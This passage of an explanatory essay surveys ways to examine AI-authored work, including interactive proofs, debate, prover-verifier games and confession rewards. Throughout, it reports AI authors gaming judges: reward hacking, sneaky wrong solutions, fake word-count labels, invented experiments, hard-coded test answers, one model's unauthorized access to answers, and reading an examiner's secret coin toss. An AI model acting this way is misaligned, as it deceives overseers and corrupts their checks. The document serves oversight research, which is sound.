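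An examiner can also ask the candidate to change the work and predict the result. Suppose the river readings were 30 milligrams per liter in July and 34 in August, and the legal limit for the annual average is 50. The examiner asks the candidate to recalculate the average as if the other ten months averaged 55. The answer is 51.2, just over the limit, so the thesis's conclusion depends on ten months of readings that nobody took. The candidate could be working in good faith and discover the problem along with the examiner.

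If the work is a program, the examiner can ask for a change and a prediction of the new output, then run the program to check. A student who has memorized an explanation of someone else's code may not know which line to change. An AI probably will, even if it didn't write the original, so a successful change is weaker evidence about who did the work. The test may still reveal a bug. If doubling every price in a program leaves the total bill unchanged, something is wrong, no matter how well the code is explained.

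### A protocol that training can't beat

None of these methods limits how convincing a dishonest author could become. For some mathematical claims, though, an examiner can ask questions that even the most skillful author cannot reliably answer convincingly if the claim is false. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. Its *soundness error* is the greatest chance any author has of passing with a false claim.

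The best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabeling the points of one can turn it into the other. Four points joined in a square are not isomorphic to a triangle with a fourth point attached to one corner, although both have four points and four lines.

Suppose the author claims that two large graphs, A and B, are not isomorphic. Each round goes as follows:

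1. The examiner secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The examiner shuffles the labels on the chosen graph at random and shows the author the result.
3. The author says which graph it came from. A wrong answer ends the defense in a fail.

If the claim is true, the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals, so an author who can recognize the pattern will always answer correctly. If the claim is false, A and B have the same pattern, and shuffling either one produces the same results with the same probabilities. The author then can't tell which one the examiner chose and can only guess, which will be right half the time. An author defending a false claim therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing 10 rounds and a less than one in a million chance of passing 20.

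Fluency, rehearsal and unlimited computing power don't change these odds. A model trained on the verdicts couldn't learn to defend false claims better, because no pattern in its successful guesses would help it make the next one. It could get better verdicts only by making true claims and improving at recognizing graphs.

The guarantee depends on keeping the coin toss hidden from the author. An author who could read the examiner's memory or predict its random numbers would pass every time. Training would strongly reward finding a way to do this, and Claude Mythos has already gained unauthorized access to the answers for one of its tasks. The guarantee also covers only false passes, so an author who makes a true claim but can't tell the graphs apart will probably fail.

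The same standard applies to random sampling. If the claim is that all 200 parts are sound, the worst case is a single flawed part, so checking 20 parts at random gives a soundness error of 90%. For the weaker claim that fewer than 10 parts are flawed, the error is 34%. Both figures assume that the examiner recognizes any flaw in the parts they check.

### Questioning two copies separately

Police often question suspects separately so that they can't adjust their stories to fit each other. Vrij (2010) points out that two liars questioned about the same event have to give accounts that are plausible and also match. The pairs in the lunch study had agreed on a story, but not on where everything was in the restaurant.

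An examiner could easily question two copies of an AI author in separate conversations and compare their answers, but copies of one model have learned the same habits and may invent the same details without coordinating. If both have to make up the computer used in an experiment, they may well choose the same popular one.

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that an experiment took place, and that two authors who ran it would agree on some detail 90% of the time. If two liars who made up the detail independently would agree 10% of the time, agreement raises the probability that the experiment took place to 90%. If the liars are instead two copies of a model that would invent the same detail 80% of the time, agreement raises the probability only to 53%.

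Questions are more useful if someone defending a false story can't answer all of them consistently. Suppose two authors claim that a map can be colored with three colors so that no neighboring regions match. The examiner picks a border at random and asks the first author for the colors of the regions on either side. The examiner then picks one of those two regions at random and asks the second author, who can't hear the first, for its color. The authors pass the round if the first author's two colors are different and both authors give the same color for the region they were both asked about.

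If the claim is false, every coloring of the map gives some pair of neighbors the same color. Suppose the second author's plan makes the regions on both sides of one border red. When the examiner picks that border, the first author must name two different colors to pass, so at least one won't be red. The examiner then has at least a 50% chance of asking the second author about a region where the answers differ.

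On a map with 50 borders, this catches a false claim at least once in every 100 rounds on average. After 500 rounds, the authors' chance of passing is below 1%. A single author could make up two different colors at every border, so the examiner needs a second author who doesn't know what the first was asked.

Agreeing on every color beforehand doesn't improve these odds, so the authors can be copies of the same model. But they must not be able to communicate once questioning starts, whether through shared memory or a file both can edit.

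An examiner could check a reported experiment by asking one copy how many runs there were and how long each took, and asking the other for the total computing time. This might catch a careless lie, but a careful one could pass because the numbers in a made-up experiment can be consistent. The examiner would then need evidence the copies didn't write, such as the bill from the company that owns the computers.

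### Why most work has no such protocol

The graph and map protocols work because the claims are exact, the examiner can check the answers mechanically, and mathematics guarantees that an author defending a false claim can't reliably answer correctly. But claims like "this river's pollution is within the legal limit" and "this bridge is safe" depend on facts about the world, and an author's defense of either can be entirely consistent even if the claim is false.

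Formal proofs are an exception because computer scientists can rewrite them so that a false claim produces errors in many places, which lets an examiner reject it after a few random checks. In practice, a checker such as Lean can often go through the whole proof, so nobody needs to question the author about whether it is correct.

Similar methods can prove that a computer ran a particular program on particular data and got a particular result. When an AI author claims to have run an analysis, such a proof could let the examiner verify the claim instead of relying on a convincing story. But someone still has to decide whether the program and data were the right ones. The river candidate could prove that the spreadsheet had averaged the July and August readings correctly, but an annual figure based on those two months would still be wrong.

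## Which protocols reward sound work over a good performance?

Most claims have no mathematical protocol to test them, but an examiner can still try to make unsound work harder to pass. Researchers have tried four main designs with AI authors:

| Design | What raises the author's reward | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent | Convincing a judge who also hears a critic | A critic that can find flaws and a judge that can check them |
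| Outside checks | Passing tests, or matching records the author can't change | Tests or records that cover the claim |
| An examiner that trains too | Giving correct answers that convince an examiner trained on earlier tricks | Many problems with known answers |
| Separate confessions | Reporting its own failures honestly, whatever the verdict | A reward for the report that has no effect on the verdict |

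### Debate and consultancy

In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer and a judge questions it, much as an examiner questions an author. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using questions about science fiction stories that the AIs could read but the judges couldn't. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the consultant had to defend the wrong one half the time. Software showed the judges which quotations really came from the story.

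| Judges | Correct without help | Correct with consultancy | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model choose the most convincing. This made the AI judges more accurate in debates, because debaters improved more when arguing for the right answer. Consultants improved more when arguing for the wrong answer, so judges became less accurate in consultancies.

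People misjudged consultancies most often because they failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier study of human consultants, who often obscured the relevant evidence. A judge who hears only one side has little defense against this steering. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a single AI was equally persuasive arguing for true or false claims when its listeners had been unsure beforehand. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

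Khan and colleagues chose the best arguments from existing models. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model to win, again with stories hidden from the judge. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training raised how often the judge sided with the consultant from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

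After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also showed the arguments to another AI judge. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

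Most of the benefit of debate came from hearing both sides, not from the debaters answering each other. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate.

### A critic for work the examiner can see

In both these studies, a second speaker could help just by quoting a passage the judge hadn't seen. An examiner usually has the thesis or the code, so an opponent has to offer more than quotations.

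In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model gave an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole answer judged whether it was right. They compared this with a consultancy, in which the strong model defended its own answer, as authors normally do in an oral defense.

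The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. With a drop of that size, an examiner who had been passing 40% of unsound work would still pass 30% to 33% of it.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer less often once it had a critic, and summarized the critic's disagreement as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says, before relying on a critic.

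They used existing models without training them to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead trained a model both to solve competition-style math problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker model voted on each solution eight times. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to get wrong solutions past the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the author's accuracy stayed near its peak. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A version that learned from an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the slightly higher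 peak, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

The critic can learn to perform too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. They solved it by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a complicated flaw. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the author became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. An examiner who believes such objections will fail sound work.

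*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) proposes using several judges, because a dishonest debater could exploit an error that one judge makes consistently.

### Cross-examination

A critic in a debate can cross-examine the author as a lawyer would an opposing witness, asking specific questions and holding it to its answers. The aim is to narrow a disagreement about the whole artifact to something the judge can check.

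Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the calculation step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, saying that the software library used there doesn't work that way. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version. The judge can now settle the argument by looking up which version the system runs, without understanding the rest of the program.

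The reviewer could reach the same point by asking questions. If the author is an AI, the reviewer could question a copy saved earlier in the debate. That copy would have no record of the later argument, so it couldn't adjust its answers to fit.

There is little evidence so far that questioning adds much to a good first criticism. When Khan and colleagues let human judges comment and ask questions during a debate, the judges' accuracy stayed the same. Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument and also found no measurable difference. But these experiments tested judges' questions and prepared speeches, not a critic trained to cross-examine. Extra rounds may also matter more in training. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the author learned to fool it sooner, but letting the author reply to the critic made up for this.

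### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination works if the critic knows roughly where to look. In an *obfuscated argument*, both sides may know there is a mistake, but neither can find it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose an author claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. The author divides the numbers that could be the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true and one is false. The critic has to choose one to challenge and will probably choose a true one. If it chooses the false one, the author splits that range into ten smaller ones. The critic usually loses, even though it knows that the author is wrong.

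*Prover-estimator debate* has the critic estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The author then chooses a claim to argue further and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. This continues with smaller and smaller claims until a human can check one.

In the example, the critic can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. The author doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't tell which estimate to attack. Suppose it picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low. In a simplified version of the scoring, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The claim is true nine times in ten, so the author gains nothing on average. The critic has still rejected the author's conclusion, because the number can't be prime if one of the claims is false.

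Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic can do this against any dishonest author without needing vastly more computing power than the author has. But the computation in their proof grows very quickly with the number of claims at each step. It includes a factor of 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten, so authors would have to split their arguments into only a few claims at each step.

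Some sound work also fails. An honest author can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the individual claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose an author claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the author's claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. But if a program works only when all 100 of its functions do, a 1% doubt about each could add up to complete doubt about the program. An author with a correct program might therefore lose unless it could offer a more stable argument, such as a set of overlapping tests.

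Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability. The theorem describes what the best strategies would achieve, but training a language model is not guaranteed to find them.

### Checking references against search logs

An examiner who can check the work directly doesn't need a debate. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the answer key produced the most accurate author. Most claims in an oral defense have no answer key, but some can be checked against records.

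InternAdvocate, a model that Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, writes replies to peer reviewers and can search an index of 593,092 computer science papers. The search tool logs every paper it returns, and during training, software compared each reference in a reply with that log. If the title and identifier of even one reference didn't match a paper in the log, the whole reply received a 1-point penalty.

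Training targeted traceable references and raised the model's average score for them from −0.70 to 0.86, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.90 on the same test. People preferred InternAdvocate's replies to those of the papers' human authors in 80% of comparisons, up from 70% before training.

But a reference can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. Su and colleagues say their systems still occasionally attribute claims to the wrong papers. The check also covers only references, so it would have let RebuttalAgent's invented experiments pass.

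The reward also did not depend on whether the paper under review was sound. The model earned the rest by following the required format and length, numbering references properly, searching once or twice, and writing a reply that resembled the human authors' reply. If those authors had defended a faulty result, the model earned more for defending it in a similar way.

An examiner could check other claims against command logs or outside records in the same way, but each kind of record takes work to set up. Training that penalizes an author for false references but not for false experiments could teach it to invent more experiments, so gaps in the records may matter more after training.

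### Training the author and the examiner together

Tests and logs won't cover every claim, so examiners still have to read explanations. An examiner with fixed habits is easy to exploit in a long training run. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, therefore trained the examiner as well.

They used school math problems with known answers. Each round of the game went as follows:

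1. The examiner, or *verifier*, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The author, or *prover*, practiced two roles. In the helpful role, it earned most for solutions that were right and convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned most for solutions that were wrong and convincing.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, became training material for the next verifier.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes some sneaky solutions to a problem about the age of Shawna's father. Shawna is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya, and her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, a sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then said that 5 times 9 was 36. After three rounds, another started from a misreading of the problem, that Shawna was five times as old as Aliya, and gave her father's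 age as 75. The later mistake is harder to notice because all the multiplication is correct.

Kirchner and colleagues measured *legibility* by asking people to judge in 45 seconds whether a solution was correct. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it became very accurate, but its solutions became hard to follow and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them. Training with the game produced about half the gain in accuracy but kept the solutions as easy to judge as before training. They call the forgone accuracy a *legibility tax*.

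The researchers also tried rewarding the author only for convincing the verifier, which is closest to rewarding it for passing an oral defense. In the early rounds, the author learned to produce convincing wrong solutions, and the researchers stopped each round when fewer than 20% of its solutions were right. The author took longer to fool later verifiers and had not fooled some of them by the end of the run. However, a small pilot study found no clear sign that people could judge these solutions any better. A verifier that keeps learning therefore helps, but the author probably also needs a reward for being right.

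The size of the verifier mattered too. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the author's computing power was too weak for the game to work. One as large as the author didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the author could predict its mistakes too easily. One with a hundredth of the author's computing power did much better, and after the first round none of the researchers' test attacks fooled it in the time allowed.

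The main drawback is that developers need many problems with known answers, which are scarce for the work that most needs an oral defense. Kirchner and colleagues also tested only one set of fairly easy problems. In another pilot study, which had design flaws, people became worse at spotting sneaky mistakes as the rounds went on. The game may therefore produce a model that is very good at deceiving people, as well as a better examiner.

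In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose avoiding the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and a second to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translated solution might not describe how the first model found the answer, but that doesn't matter if the examiner only wants to know whether the answer is right.

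### Rewarding confessions separately

An author who wants to pass usually has a reason to hide flaws. OpenAI's confession method, from December 2025, is meant to remove that reason by giving the author a separate reward for admitting flaws.

After a model gives its main answer, it writes a report that lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by reporting that it cheated.

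In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after the first sentence, which had only 11 words, and labeled the others the same way. The labels might have fooled a grader who didn't count the words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had tried to alternate the lengths but failed.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its failures that it didn't confess also depends on how often it failed. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%.

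In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model's answers became less accurate as it learned to fool the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted almost every failure. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is generally easier than inventing a consistent story that convinces a judge. That may be less true of an author that has already prepared such a story for its oral defense.

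Almost all the failures the model didn't confess came from unclear instructions or mistakes it hadn't noticed. The method can therefore reveal an invented experiment, but not a spreadsheet column that went missing without the author knowing.

A confession needs only one more response and a model to score it. But *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained the same network to do the work and to confess, so training it to confess could in theory make its work worse. The paper's method instead puts the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the main model works.

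Rewarding confessions works only if developers don't also use those confessions during training to decide which work fails. If they do, an author that confesses loses its main reward and so has a reason to stop confessing.

### An AI defending a large codebase

Suppose an AI has written a 300,000-line billing system for an electricity company and has to defend it before the company starts using it. The system has five flaws. For each design, the table gives a judgment of whether it would catch them, based on how the design works.

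| Flaw | Opponent | Tests and records | Examiner that trained with the author | Confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program recognizes the company's sample bills and prints stored answers | Probably | Yes, with new sample bills | Probably, if it has seen similar tricks | Probably |
| The author says it ran a stress test but never did | Only if it can see the logs | Yes | No | Probably |
| Customers who move on February 29 receive two bills | If it thinks of that date | Only if a test includes that date | Possibly | No |
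| Two parts of the system sometimes update an account at once and lose a payment | Possibly | Only if the tests run long enough | Probably not | Only as an uncertainty |
| The company's specification gives the wrong tax rate for farms | Only if it knows the tax rules | No | No | No |

The author knows about the stored answers and the missing stress test, so it can confess to both. A critic could also expose the stored answers by pointing to the lines that contain them, and the judge could confirm this by changing one figure on a sample bill. Questions about the stress test would be less useful without the logs, because the author could make up a plausible duration and result.

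The author doesn't know about the double billing. A critic that finds it can give the judge a date to try, and running the program once will show whether the critic is right. Training with a verifier might have taught the author to write code that makes the missing case easier to see, but Kirchner and colleagues tested only school math, so this is a guess. Asking about randomly chosen functions would probably miss a single fault in a system this large.

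The lost payments are the hardest programming error to find because they depend on exact timing. An ordinary critic may suspect such an error without being able to demonstrate it. In prover-estimator debate, the critic could instead assign a low probability to the claim that payments are safe, and the author would have to answer with extensive tests. If the company ran those tests itself, it might find the error. A correct system without enough tests would also fail, which is probably acceptable for software that handles customers' money.

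The company could start with new sample bills and the logs, which are easy to check, and then ask for a confession. It could use a critic for the parts still in doubt, scoring each answer against a checklist of evidence so that fluency counts for less. The examiner would have to train beforehand on programs with known faults.

The critic shouldn't see confessions during the author's training, because it would use them to win and the author would lose reward for being honest. After training, the critic can read the confession first and concentrate on what it leaves out, but the company would then have to avoid using the verdict to train the author again.

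None of this is likely to reveal the wrong tax rate, because the program does what the company asked for. The tests expect the same rate, and the author isn't hiding anything. Someone who knows the tax rules would have to calculate a farm's bill by hand and compare it with the system's.
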